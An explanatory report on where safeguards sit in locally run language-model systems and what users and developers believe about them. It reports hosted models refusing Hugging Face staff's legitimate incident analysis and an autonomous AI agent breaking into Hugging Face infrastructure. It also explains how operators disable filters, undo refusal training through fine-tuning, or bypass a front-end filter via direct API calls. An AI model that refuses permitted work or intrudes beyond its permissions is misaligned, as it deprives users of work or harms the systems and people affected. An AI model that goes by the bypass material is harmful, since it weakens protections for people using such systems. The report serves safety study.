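# Where users and developers believe safeguards are in locally run AI systems

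## What are the parts of a local AI system, and what can each do for safety?

A local AI system is an AI model, most often a language model, that runs on a person's own computer or an organisation's own servers. People assemble one from parts. The core is a file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people can use and modify it without the original developer's oversight or control. A program called the runtime loads the weights and generates text; Ollama and llama.cpp are two common ones. The front-end is the window or web page through which a person uses the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message.

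Ordinary hardware can run the smaller models. According to a beginner's guide from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, a model with seven billion weights takes up 5 to 10 gigabytes of disk space. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, makes larger models fit too.

A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits harmful behaviour by an AI system, or harmful use of it. In a hosted service, a company runs the model on its own servers, gives customers access over the internet, and chooses all the safeguards itself. In a local system, nobody has that job by default. The weights may come from Alibaba, the runtime from Ollama, the front-end from a third project and the instructions from the user. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes local deployment as shifting safety responsibilities from central providers to the developers who deploy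 the model.

### The path of one message

A front-end is a good place for a safeguard, but it may well not have one. When someone types a question into Open WebUI, a front-end that runs in a browser, with Ollama as the runtime behind it, the message first passes through any filters the front-end has. Open WebUI's *Filter Function* documentation describes three points at which a small program can alter the conversation: before the message goes to the model, while the reply is arriving, and after the reply is complete. Most of the examples there perform routine tasks, such as removing emojis or masking a secret key, but Open WebUI also lists blocking toxic messages and limiting how many messages a user can send among the possible uses.

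The software next uses a chat template to join the system prompt and the conversation into a single piece of text, with markers to show where each speaker begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that every model of this kind only continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both fine-tunes of the same base model (versions made by training it further on new data), but they use different markers. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

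A template contains no safety rule, but refusals probably depend on it. Models learn to refuse from conversations in one format, so a wrong format could weaken refusals along with the rest of the model's performance. This is an inference from the general warning about performance. Safety rules in a system prompt also depend on the template. If someone imports a model into Ollama without setting a template, Ollama passes the user's text to the model verbatim. That default has no slot for a system prompt, so a safety rule placed there would not reach the model.

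When the system prompt does reach the model, it can include a rule such as "do not give medical doses". The model receives the rule as more text to continue from, so the rule works only to the extent that training has made the model follow such instructions. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the system prompt was enough to substantially raise or lower a model's refusal rate. The experiments were about over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, so they don't show that a system prompt can make a model refuse the right requests.

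The runtime then produces the reply one token at a time. At each step the weights give a probability for every possible next token, and the runtime picks one. With greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token. With sampling it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens. Switching between the two methods is enough to change refusal rates slightly. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) measured this on XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused 86.0% of the prompts it should refuse under greedy decoding and 81.6% under sampling. The newer Qwen3.5-9B refused 86.5% and 84.75%. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* gives a default temperature of 0.8, so a person who never changes the settings is sampling. The experiments used high temperatures, and the drop in refusals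 at 0.8 may be smaller.

Ollama keeps these choices in a text file, the Modelfile, with separate entries for the weights, the template, the system prompt and the settings. One command displays the file for any model on the machine. Users can create a new named model by writing a new Modelfile, without changing the weights. The freeCodeCamp guide does this to make "tech-writer" from Llama 3. The name refers to the weights and the instructions together, so a user who finds "tech-writer" careful cannot tell from the name which of the two makes it careful.

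A model's weights contain the refusal behavior its developer trained into it. Zhou and colleagues tested this behavior without other safeguards by giving Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. It refused 69.0% of the harmful prompts and let 98.5% of the benign ones through. The refusal rate varied with the prompts used, since the same model refused 84.2% of 400 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

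Some systems add a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the advantage is that developers can update and adjust the guard without changing the model that answers. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that can do this job. The best detected 93–96% of harmful content on test sets that leave out borderline cases. Several guards suit local use. Llama Guard 4, which Meta optimised for English text, runs on a single graphics processor, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and an older version with one billion weights fits small devices. Other developers keep their guards in-house. Anthropic, for example, normally deploys its Constitutional Classifiers around its own models and does not offer them as a separate product.

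A guard's verdict has no effect until other software acts on it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces an open-weight guard model, leaves developers to decide how, if at all, to use the verdicts. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring verdicts by leaving every input check running and recording its decisions, but letting the rejected requests continue. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

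Adding guard software does not always increase protection either. Zhou and colleagues found that the small Qwen model blocked 69.0% of harmful prompts on its own, but only 52.0% with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia. The result deserves some caution because they were comparing the toolkit with their own system, which blocked 88.0%.

If the question requires an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, the model may produce a tool call, which names a function and the values to give it. Ollama's *Tool calling* documentation describes a loop in which the user's own code runs the function and returns the result to the model as a new message. Spring AI's *Tool Calling* documentation, written for Java programmers, treats this division as critical for security because the model never has direct access to the systems behind the tools. The application that runs the call is therefore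 the natural place for a permission check.

How much harm a bad tool call could do depends on whose permissions the application uses. Under Open WebUI's *Server-Side Tool Calling over the API*, the front-end runs the tool with the user's own credentials. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. It does not mandate any particular way of asking for approval, so a confirmation box appears only if the application's author built one.

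The parts also differ in who sets them and in how much work it takes to change them.

| Part | Who sets it first | How the person running the system can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end filter | Whoever installs the front-end | Switch it off, or send messages straight to the runtime |
| Chat template | The model's developer, or whoever packaged the download | Edit an entry in a text file |
| System prompt | The packager, the front-end's administrator or the user | Rewrite or delete the text |
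| Sampling settings | The runtime's makers or the packager, through defaults | Edit an entry in a text file |
| Weights | The model's developer, then anyone who fine-tuned or quantised them | Load a different file, or train the model further |
| Guard model | Whoever builds the system | Remove it, or ignore its verdicts |
| Tool permissions | The author of the application that runs the tools | Change the settings or the code |

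The operator can change or disable the safeguards in every row of the table. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone with access to a model can trivially disable filters outside it, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards inside any model. A local safeguard therefore restrains the operator only while the operator leaves it in place. It can still restrain other people, such as employees who use a company's model through a front-end they do not administer. And according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards.

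### What a hosted service adds

OpenAI has released models in both forms, and it is fairly plain about the difference. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the document that accompanies its open-weight gpt-oss models, the company warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its hosted products. It chose the term "model card" over "system card" because other people will build the models into many different systems. The protections that a hosted service can have and a download lacks are these:

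- The company can check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break its rules.
- It can monitor usage, and so notice a pattern of misuse that no single request would reveal.
- Rate limits cap how many requests one customer can send in a given time.
- Filters screen inputs and outputs on the company's servers, where the user cannot switch them off.
- The company can repair or withdraw the model. OpenAI did so in 2025, when outside evaluators found that an April update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

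Someone who downloads a model can rebuild some of this. Open WebUI's filters can limit rates and screen replies, and a small organisation can keep logs of its own system. But nobody can rebuild the view across all users. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that there is no central point from which to observe users once they have the weights. Developers can look for indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted models, but these do not replace that view.

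Tests of bare models therefore measure only part of what a customer of a hosted service encounters. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models?* states that its tests excluded custom prompts, output filtering, rate limiting and other production safeguards. Similarly, someone who has watched a chatbot decline a request on a company's website has seen the combined effect of weights, prompt and filters, but the download may include only the weights.

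### Four meanings of "safe"

People who call a local model safe may mean that it refuses harmful requests, that its answers are reliable, that their data stay private, or that the computer is secure. Different parts of the system provide these properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The freeCodeCamp guide's claim that running a model locally "ensures full data privacy" is true as long as no part of the system contacts an outside server. But *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed model servers, notes that Ollama can also pass requests to models in the cloud, and a web-search tool has to send its query to an outside server.

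*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts a July 2026 incident in which a local model was safer than hosted models for its users' privacy, and useful because it did not refuse their requests. An autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model on their own servers. The refused requests had sent material to outside providers, but the evidence given to GLM 5.2 stayed on the company's servers. Hugging Face still recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards, with a vetted local model as a fallback for this kind of work.

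Security concerns the software around the weights. Ollama's network interface can be used to create, copy and delete models as well as generate text, which matters a good deal if strangers can reach it. Front-ends also have ordinary software flaws, which refusal training does not address. Open WebUI can run entirely offline, yet according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-45365*, an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, versions before 0.8.11 let any logged-in user reach models that the administrator had restricted.

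A model that refuses every harmful request can still be unreliable, for example by giving a wrong dose in answer to an innocent question. Automatic checks for false answers are weak. Zhou and colleagues generated several versions of each answer and treated disagreement among them as a warning sign. On 400 answers, 64 of them false, this method scored 0.723, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was the best of the methods they compared.

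### How to test where a safeguard is

To test whether one part of a system contributes to refusals, a tester can change that part, keep the rest fixed, and compare how many of the same requests the system stops before and after. A different number means the part was contributing. If the number doesn't change, the part may have no effect, or another part may be stopping the same requests.

An invented example shows why one comparison is not enough. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a local system with an output filter and a safety rule in its system prompt, turning each on and off in every combination. Each number is the count of requests stopped.

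| | With the safety prompt | Without the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 95 | 85 |
| Without the filter | 80 | 40 |

The 40 refusals in the last cell come from the weights. The filter adds 15 when the safety prompt is in place (95 − 80) and 45 when it is not (85 − 40), so its contribution depends on what else is running. The same is true of the prompt, which adds 10 with the filter and 40 without it. Together they add 55 to the bare model's 40, less than the sum of their separate contributions (45 + 40 = 85), because either part alone would have stopped many of the same requests.

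In this invented example, the filter stops three quarters of the requests that would otherwise get through, with or without the prompt. It cuts them from 60 to 15 without the prompt and from 20 to 5 with it. The share is the same only because the invented numbers make the filter equally good at catching requests that get past the prompt and requests that get past the model alone. A real filter may stop a different share in each case, so a single figure may not describe its effect.

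Zhou and colleagues ran a real experiment like this, with 400 HarmBench requests and two checks, one on inputs and one on outputs. With both checks on, only one attack succeeded (0.25%). Removing only the output check changed nothing, removing only the input check raised the success rate to 6.75%, and removing both raised it to 16.5%. Without the input check, the output check therefore lowered the success rate by 9.75 percentage points, stopping about 59% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A tester who tried the output check only with the input check on could conclude that it was useless and delete it, leaving no backup if the input check failed.

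With 100 requests and a true rate of 80%, chance alone moves the count by about 4 either way, so small differences mean little without more requests or repeated runs. The tester should also send harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The system that Zhou and colleagues built let through 89.5% of benign prompts, compared with 98.5% for the bare model. Waibl and colleagues warn that attack prompts which researchers tuned against one model are a poor test of a guard, because the guard's score then partly reflects that model.

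The safeguards that apply can also depend on how a request reaches the model. According to a copy of its documentation from March 2026, Open WebUI ran its filter on finished replies to messages from the web page, but not on replies to requests that a script sent directly to the programming interface. Later versions may differ, but at that time a scripted test would have missed a safeguard that every ordinary user had. Comparing a company's chatbot with the downloadable model of the same name, as many people have done with DeepSeek's models, is even less informative. The system prompt, the filters and sometimes the weights are all different, so testers can't tell which of them caused a difference in refusals.

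## What do people who run models locally believe about safety?

Most people who run a model on their own computer will never test it in this way, so their ideas about its safeguards come from experience, reading and guesswork. No published study seems to have examined which part of the system they think refuses a request, or which part they think keeps it safe. The closest evidence is a study of a forum for local users, a survey about sharing personal data, and several studies of people who use hosted chatbots. All of these had other purposes, so any conclusions about these beliefs are partly inference.

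### What members of r/LocalLLaMA want

r/LocalLLaMA is a section of Reddit where people discuss running and adapting open models. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used topic modelling, which groups similar texts statistically, to sort the posts into 56 topics. They picked 23 topics relevant to their questions and sampled from the posts with the most comments, leaving out those that were only about closed models, operating system problems or particular hardware. The first author then labelled the comments by theme. Nobody else labelled them independently, though the team met regularly to discuss the labels.

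The paper gives the sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one passage, and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. The two groups of posts it describes, 55 on openness and adoption and 79 on development, add up to 134, but its average of 119.46 comments per post fits 14,813 comments on 124 posts. Its table of topics adds up to 132. The figure of 2,270 may cover only the comments that received a label, but the paper doesn't explain it. The discrepancy matters little here, because a study of this kind can show that members hold a view but not how many of them do.

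Members often gave control as one of their main reasons for running models locally. One complained that unannounced updates to a hosted service had broken their workflows, and another got wildly different answers when they gave the same service an identical prompt. A model file on a user's own disk changes only when the user replaces it. Members also wanted privacy. One didn't want to send code and documents to "some American company that's getting rich off my data", and another needed a local model to protect the patients in a therapy project.

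Members who mentioned the safety filters of proprietary models tended to dislike them. Lee and colleagues describe this as a complaint about "paternalistic" filters, and one member compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Open-weight models appealed to these members by letting them set their own safety standards. Many used "uncensored" fine-tunes, which refuse fewer requests, for things like horror stories and erotic role-play. Some defended the role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

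They also saw little risk in letting anyone fine-tune a model, arguing that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available. Some thought large companies used "safety" as a pretext to shape regulation in their favour. Others warned that removing models from trusted websites would push people towards a black market with less secure downloads.

Not all commenters thought the risk was low. Lee and colleagues coded 14 comments as high perceived risk and 14 as low, although they put the total for the theme at only 20. The two groups may also have been talking about different things. The example of high perceived risk is a complaint about companies that sell AI companions and probably harvest their customers' data, and someone could make that complaint and still think open models are harmless. Few of the comments on openness and adoption were about censorship (34) or risk (20), compared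 with privacy (129) and tinkering (284).

### Where members think restrictions come from

Lee and colleagues studied what members mean by an "open" model, why they adopt one, and how they solve problems together. They didn't ask where restrictions come from, but some of the comments imply an answer.

These members directed their complaints about paternalism at proprietary models, which suggests that they see restrictions as something a company imposes on its customers. One member wanted to know "that the llm isn't augmented behind the API", meaning that the company had not added anything hidden between the model and the customer. Some professional users have the same worry. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a research interview system whose developers chose local models partly because hosted ones may contain undisclosed system prompts. Someone who sees restrictions only as something a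 company imposes would expect to avoid them by downloading the weights.

Other comments show that at least some members know a downloaded model can include trained refusals. Uncensored fine-tunes are popular on the forum, and training a model to refuse less makes sense only if its refusals are in the weights. When someone asked what members wanted from the next version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, they asked for looser content filters. Gemma doesn't use Google's servers when it runs on a home computer, so by "filters" they probably meant trained behaviour. Another member argued that trying to stop a model from producing sexual content makes the whole model worse, which sounds like a claim about training.

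Members said much more about restrictions that got in their way than about what keeps a local system safe. Judging by their reasons for using one, they believe that their privacy is protected because the model runs locally, and that the model stays reliable because its file doesn't change. For security, they rely on downloading from sources they trust. One member trusted code and data from Hugging Face and from GitHub, where programmers share code, but not from "a random torrent", and two of the sampled threads were about security problems with GGUF, a file format for model weights. Members who want to set their own standards presumably rely on their own judgement to deal with harmful output. These beliefs are all inferred, since nobody asked members to name a safeguard.

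The forum is also unrepresentative of local users in general. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, and people who post about quantisation probably know more than people who have just installed their first model. The comments end in January 2025, so they don't cover the many people who have started running models locally since then.

### Do local users share more because they feel in control?

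Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *AI is from the devil*, surveyed 422 people about the personal data they share with chatbots. 138 used only hosted services, 41 used only a local model, 122 used both, and 121 used neither. People who used both shared more than those who used only hosted services, and the difference was large for sensitive subjects. The table gives the percentage of each group who had never shared that kind of data with a hosted service.

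| Kind of data | Hosted services only (138 people) | Hosted and local (122 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 54.3% | 19.7% |
| Religion | 62.3% | 29.5% |
| Sexual and dating activities | 68.1% | 40.2% |
| Political views | 52.2% | 27.0% |
| Physical health | 39.1% | 18.0% |
| Account credentials | 92.0% | 83.6% |

Zufferey and colleagues told people who ran a local model to leave it out and report only what they shared with services such as ChatGPT. The answers therefore don't show that running a model locally makes people feel in control of their data and so more willing to share it. Control over their own computers can't directly explain the difference, because it gives them no control over what a company does with data on its servers.

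The survey gives little support for an indirect effect, in which running a model makes people feel more competent with AI in general and therefore more relaxed about hosted services. People who ran local models were about as worried about hosted services as people who didn't, with no significant difference for any kind of data. The two groups also scored almost the same on a standard measure of how much people care about controlling their data (4.79 and 4.75 on a seven-point scale). That measure is only a rough test of the effect, because a person can want control without believing they have it.

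Zufferey and colleagues themselves suggest a simpler explanation, which is heavier use. More than 70% of the people who used both kinds of system used hosted services every day, compared with about 42% of those who used only hosted services. People who used both also used hosted services for more personal purposes. 40% used them for emotional support, compared with 12% of the hosted-only group, and 56% used them for personal development, compared with 24%. Someone who asks a chatbot for emotional support is likely to mention their mental health. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking how often people shared each kind of data when it was relevant, but someone who had never had reason to mention religion would still have answered "never".

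Frequent use may also make people more trusting of chatbots, whether or not they run models locally. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 people in the United States for *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* and found that those who used chatbots more often trusted them more and saw less risk in them. It is unclear whether use causes trust, since people who trust chatbots will also use them more.

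The comparison leaves out the 41 people who used only local models, because they had no hosted service to report on. They may include the people who cared most about privacy and gave up hosted services. If so, the 122 who kept using both are a selected group, and their openness with hosted services is weak evidence about local users as a whole.

Some of the people counted as local users may not have run a model locally. Zufferey and colleagues first screened 1,993 English speakers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. Of these, 86% used hosted services, and 36% of that group said they also ran a local model. Another 6% of those screened said they used only a local one. The total is about 37% of everyone screened, which is high for software that takes some skill to install. Some of them may have been thinking of a phone app that sends every message to a company's servers,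 and so been wrong about where the model runs. The researchers didn't ask which model or software people used, so this can't be checked. However, local use was more common in countries with slower internet connections (a correlation of −0.62 across 21 countries), as one would expect if people did need a model that works offline.

### How far people trust local privacy

About half of the local users in the survey gave privacy as a reason for running a model themselves, and at least as many gave availability. They chose from a list, which may have prompted some to tick privacy who wouldn't have thought of it otherwise. The list offered availability, privacy, performance, price and "other", but not fewer refusals, so the survey can't show whether the dislike of filters on r/LocalLLaMA is widespread.

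Zufferey and colleagues seem to have shared the belief that local use is private. They left local models out of their questions about sharing because they thought these models raised no privacy issue. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) challenges that assumption. It reports very uneven results from tests of two programs that people use to run models at home, with four families of open-weight models. Whether a prompt stayed confidential depended on the software around the weights: which model files it accepts, how long it keeps data in memory, what it saves to disk, and how well it separates one program's requests from another's.

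Some users don't trust an AI system just because it runs locally. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a trial of ChatQDA, a tool for analysing research data, in which 75% of participants agreed that they were concerned about data collection and privacy during use. They accepted that local use should protect privacy in theory, but they couldn't check how developers had built the model or whether it contained malicious code. On r/LocalLLaMA, a member told a developer that usage data collection should be off by default.

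### How users of hosted chatbots explain refusals

Three quarters of the local users in the survey (122 of 163) also used hosted services, and they may well apply ideas about one to the other. Research on hosted chatbots is therefore relevant, but it is not evidence about what people believe once they run a model themselves.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing where people think refusals originate. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about the use of chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. One user was asking about a prayer when "suddenly the safety model pops up", and described flat refusals as "clearly different from the main system" and "corporate". Another preferred flat refusals to gentle ones because they made it obvious that "something you said is tripping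 the system".

These users seem to think that something other than the model produced the refusal. They may have been right, because a hosted service can have filters outside the model. But someone who explains every refusal this way could easily expect a downloaded model to answer everything. Some people believe, for example, that DeepSeek's models aren't censored when downloaded. Six interviews are too few to show how common the view is, and Tang and colleagues didn't ask the users to explain how refusals work.

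Users can learn little about the source of a refusal from its wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason in the text. Most of the models gave ethical reasons, for example that the request was harmful or illegal, which don't show which part of the system refused it. Even a mention of guidelines is weak evidence of the source, because a model can learn in training to mention guidelines when its prompt contains none. The clearest sign of a separate safeguard was an error message showing that a filter had blocked the request, which appeared in 2% of cases.

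Some refusals don't look like refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated prepared answers from simulated chatbots. Of the ways to decline a request, they reacted best to vague, general information that didn't say the chatbot was refusing, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A developer who follows that preference will make the safeguard harder to notice, and users who don't notice a safeguard can't correctly judge where it is. The user in Tang and colleagues' study who preferred flat refusals made a similar complaint, calling the gentler kind "camouflaged".

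*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it refused some questions than when it always answered. In the experiment, 599 people each received 18 exchanges with a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, and whose answers were a mix of true and false. However, the questions it refused were harmless, and it refused them for lack of knowledge. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon might still lead people to think the whole system is careful. The participants also rated accuracy, not safety more broadly.

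People also have mistaken ideas about how chatbots work in general. Wang, Taft and colleagues (*Beyond PII*, 2025) asked 240 people in the United States which personal details, such as age or occupation, a language model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance. Wang and colleagues also review interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which some users assumed that a chatbot works like a search engine. Malki and colleagues found that many people misunderstood what happens when they delete their data or opt out of training. Someone who pictures a search engine might imagine a safeguard as a list of forbidden results rather than as behaviour the model has learned. This is a guess that a study could test.

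### Mistaken belief and informed rejection

Many local users would deny that they are mistaken. They know that developers train models to refuse, but they disagree about which requests a model should refuse, so they choose one that refuses less. The forum study supports this. Lee and colleagues point out that safety researchers treat the possibility of undoing a model's safety training as a risk of open release, while members of r/LocalLLaMA look for models in which someone has undone it. Forum members are also well informed about other weaknesses of open models. They argue about missing training data and restrictive licences, and when someone posts an impressive test result, others ask whether the poster picked the easy tasks.

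This is a disagreement about values, specifically about who should decide what a model may say and how much weight to give to misuse by other people. Better documentation wouldn't settle it, since people who download an uncensored fine-tune because it doesn't refuse requests won't be alarmed to read that on the model card.

A researcher could separate the two cases by asking for predictions. Suppose someone runs an uncensored fine-tune in a front-end with no filter, and the researcher asks what will happen if a teenager in the house asks it for help with self-harm. If the person expects the model to answer and accepts that, they have knowingly rejected the safeguard. If they expect the front-end to block the request, they are mistaken, whatever their values. The researcher could then run the request and compare the result with the prediction. Nobody seems to have asked whether people think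 a model would still refuse a given request if they deleted the system prompt, switched off a filter or moved the weights to another computer, and the same method would work for that question.

Some of the arguments on r/LocalLLaMA depend on facts as well as values, so someone could reject safeguards on principle and still be wrong about what they prevent. One member's claim that uncensored models reason better, for example, can be tested. Open models may also change the amount of harm, even though bad actors will exist without them.

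Someone can also want an uncensored model without understanding it. One commenter on the forum asked for a step-by-step guide to installing "the 7b uncensored", which doesn't show that they knew which other protections the system had or lacked. Even the experts may not check everything. Members pooled their results to find out how much quality a model loses when quantisation reduces its weights to 8, 6, 5 or 4 bits. Lee and colleagues describe no similar effort to find out whether refusals change, although they weren't looking for one.

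An informed choice also covers only the person who makes it. One member of r/LocalLLaMA described working on a system that patients can talk to when their therapist is unavailable. The member didn't say in the comment what safeguards the system has, and may have chosen them with great care. But the patients did not choose the weights, the prompt or the filters, and they can't have agreed to go without a safeguard if they didn't know it was missing.

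## Whom do developers expect to have handled safety?

A developer who builds a local system for patients, pupils or employees decides for them which safeguards to build and which to leave to the people who made the parts. Researchers have interviewed developers about this more directly than they have interviewed ordinary users. But most of those developers reuse AI models of many kinds, and the published details identify few of them as running a language model on their own hardware.

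### Reliance on companies and popular components

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software around pre-trained models, which somebody else has trained. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each, recruiting 13 through Hugging Face and 5 through their own contacts, and set aside two interviews that produced nothing useful. They then surveyed 86 people with experience building AI software. Finally, they sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, into the kinds of failure the interviewees had described.

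Eight of the 16 remaining interviewees trusted companies to have followed good practice in preventing failures. Often they relied on the reputation of the company that supplied a model or dataset. One open-source developer, with 15 years' experience in software but only one in deep learning, had noticed that many people choose Meta's models, and said of them, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Four interviewees trusted popular models, libraries and datasets to be sound. One of these expected fewer "adversarial attacks" with safetensors, a file format that stores weights without executable code. That is correct for malicious code hidden in a download, but the format has no effect on prompts that trick a model into misbehaving, which many people also call adversarial attacks.

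The developer who trusted safetensors also ran Llama Guard on the model's output and got a notification of every prompt, so people who rely on a supplier for one thing can still add their own safeguards. Seven of the 16 developers filtered inputs or outputs. The published counts don't show how many of those seven were also among the eight who relied on companies.

Half of the 16 interviewees mentioned relying on companies, which is a rough measure of how common this reliance is. Gao and colleagues say they included a practice in their survey if at least half the interviewees had mentioned it. Reliance on companies just met that threshold, but they report no survey score for it, so the survey doesn't give a better estimate.

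It is also unclear what the interviewees relied on companies to prevent. The interviewers asked about "AI safety", and people took this to include false answers, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable behaviour as well as harmful output. A developer who trusts Meta to have dealt with bias may not have thought about whether a model will refuse to help someone hurt themselves.

Interviewees did less checking when choosing a model than later. Five of the 16 looked into a model's known risks before using it, and three examined the data behind it, while 14 tested for failures at some point. Testing the finished system can reveal that a supplier's safeguard is missing, so trusting the supplier early on is less dangerous. However, the tests varied a good deal. One interviewee asked the model a few randomly chosen questions to see whether the answers were safe, and others combined automatic scoring with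 human review.

Developers may trust reputations partly because they have little else to go on. Survey respondents rated poor documentation as a challenge at 4.26 out of 5 on average, tied with staff shortages for the highest rating, though only four interviewees had raised it. One of them said that published benchmarks often don't match a project's subject. Another interviewee described the disclaimers in their own documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for failures, so developers who complain about suppliers' thin documentation may be giving their own users something similar.

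### Is misuse the concern developers neglect?

Survey respondents rated the importance of eight concerns. They rated irresponsible or unintended use of the software lowest, with an average of 4.21 out of 5, yet it appeared in 270 of the 874 incidents (30.9%). In a typical case, an employer let software dismiss staff without any human check. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to this kind of failure.

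The comparison is weaker than it looks. The eight scores all lie within 0.35 points of each other, with a high of 4.56, and 81% of respondents called irresponsible use very or extremely important. The incident database collects publicly visible failures, so even a serious flaw in a training dataset is unlikely to appear in it. The technology also differs, since 43% of the incidents involved computer vision, such as self-driving cars, compared with 15% of the respondents' projects. Developers seem to take misuse seriously but rank it slightly below problems with data and reliability.

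Giving misuse even a slightly lower priority could matter in a local system, because if the application's developer doesn't plan for misuse, nobody upstream can notice it.

Gao and colleagues recorded each interviewee's field, experience and type of organisation, but the published table doesn't show where their models ran. Several interviewees kept data and training on their own premises to prevent leaks, which is the closest the study comes to local use. Thirteen of the 16 worked with language, so the findings probably apply better to language models than to most other kinds. The findings are based on what interviewees said they did, and the researchers did not observe their work.

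### Why responsibility stops at the edge of a component

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) offers an explanation for this kind of reliance. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who work on AI: employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. The paper appeared two months before ChatGPT, so it describes how people thought about AI components before the current generation of open-weight models.

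The argument starts from modularity, the practice of dividing a large program into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. This makes large programs manageable, but a programmer who uses a part this way doesn't learn what data went into it, and its author doesn't learn who will use it. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus say that this makes it harder for people to feel responsible, because nobody has all the knowledge they would need to judge the harm. People then divide responsibility along the same lines as the technical work. Interviewees readily agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone else in the chain should deal with it.

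An engineer who built machine translation demonstrations from existing models and an open-source framework said his team was "not taking the full responsibility" for the framework, because other people had written it. He placed "the final responsibility" with the client who would eventually deploy a translation service. He expected any engineer in the field to know about bias, but he didn't think it was his job to check the demonstrations' translations for it, even though he controlled them. Researchers sometimes sum up findings like these by saying that engineers take responsibility only for the component they control, but he took less than that. Widder and Nafus believe he was sincere. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be useful for research on ethics.

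People's answers depended on how far they were from the final user. One person who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. The technical lead of a virtual-reality company, who was much closer to his customers, said his company vetted them. He was also uneasy about depending on Facebook's hardware and shop, which he likened to "putting our foundation on sand".

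Open-source developers may also object on principle to controlling how people use their software. One interviewee said that the whole point of open source is that you "can't control what people do". Anyone who publishes model weights lacks that control, but they can still make some uses harder. Another interviewee's team had removed tools that made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person. They knew that a determined user could still train a recognition model. Widder and Nafus use this case to argue that developers should ask what their software makes easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control, because they almost never do.

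Some companies did act on how others used their software. One cancelled a contract after news reports that a customer was using its framework unethically. It could do so because it knew who the customer was. Another interviewee preferred to release software to people who had signed up with an email address, so that his team could contact them. Developers can do neither when people download their software anonymously.

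Twenty-seven interviews can show that people in many kinds of organisation think this way, but not how common the view is. It is more useful to know whether people who publish the models that local users download also think this way.

### What publishers of open-weight models expect

Some developers expect others to have handled safety, according to Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Navigating Uncertainties*. The researchers interviewed 17 people in the United States or Europe who had published generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Most had fine-tuned an existing model, while others had trained one from scratch or made a distilled model, a smaller one that imitates the outputs of a larger one. Six had models with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The interviews were about documentation, including who should report a model's biases, performance and proper uses.

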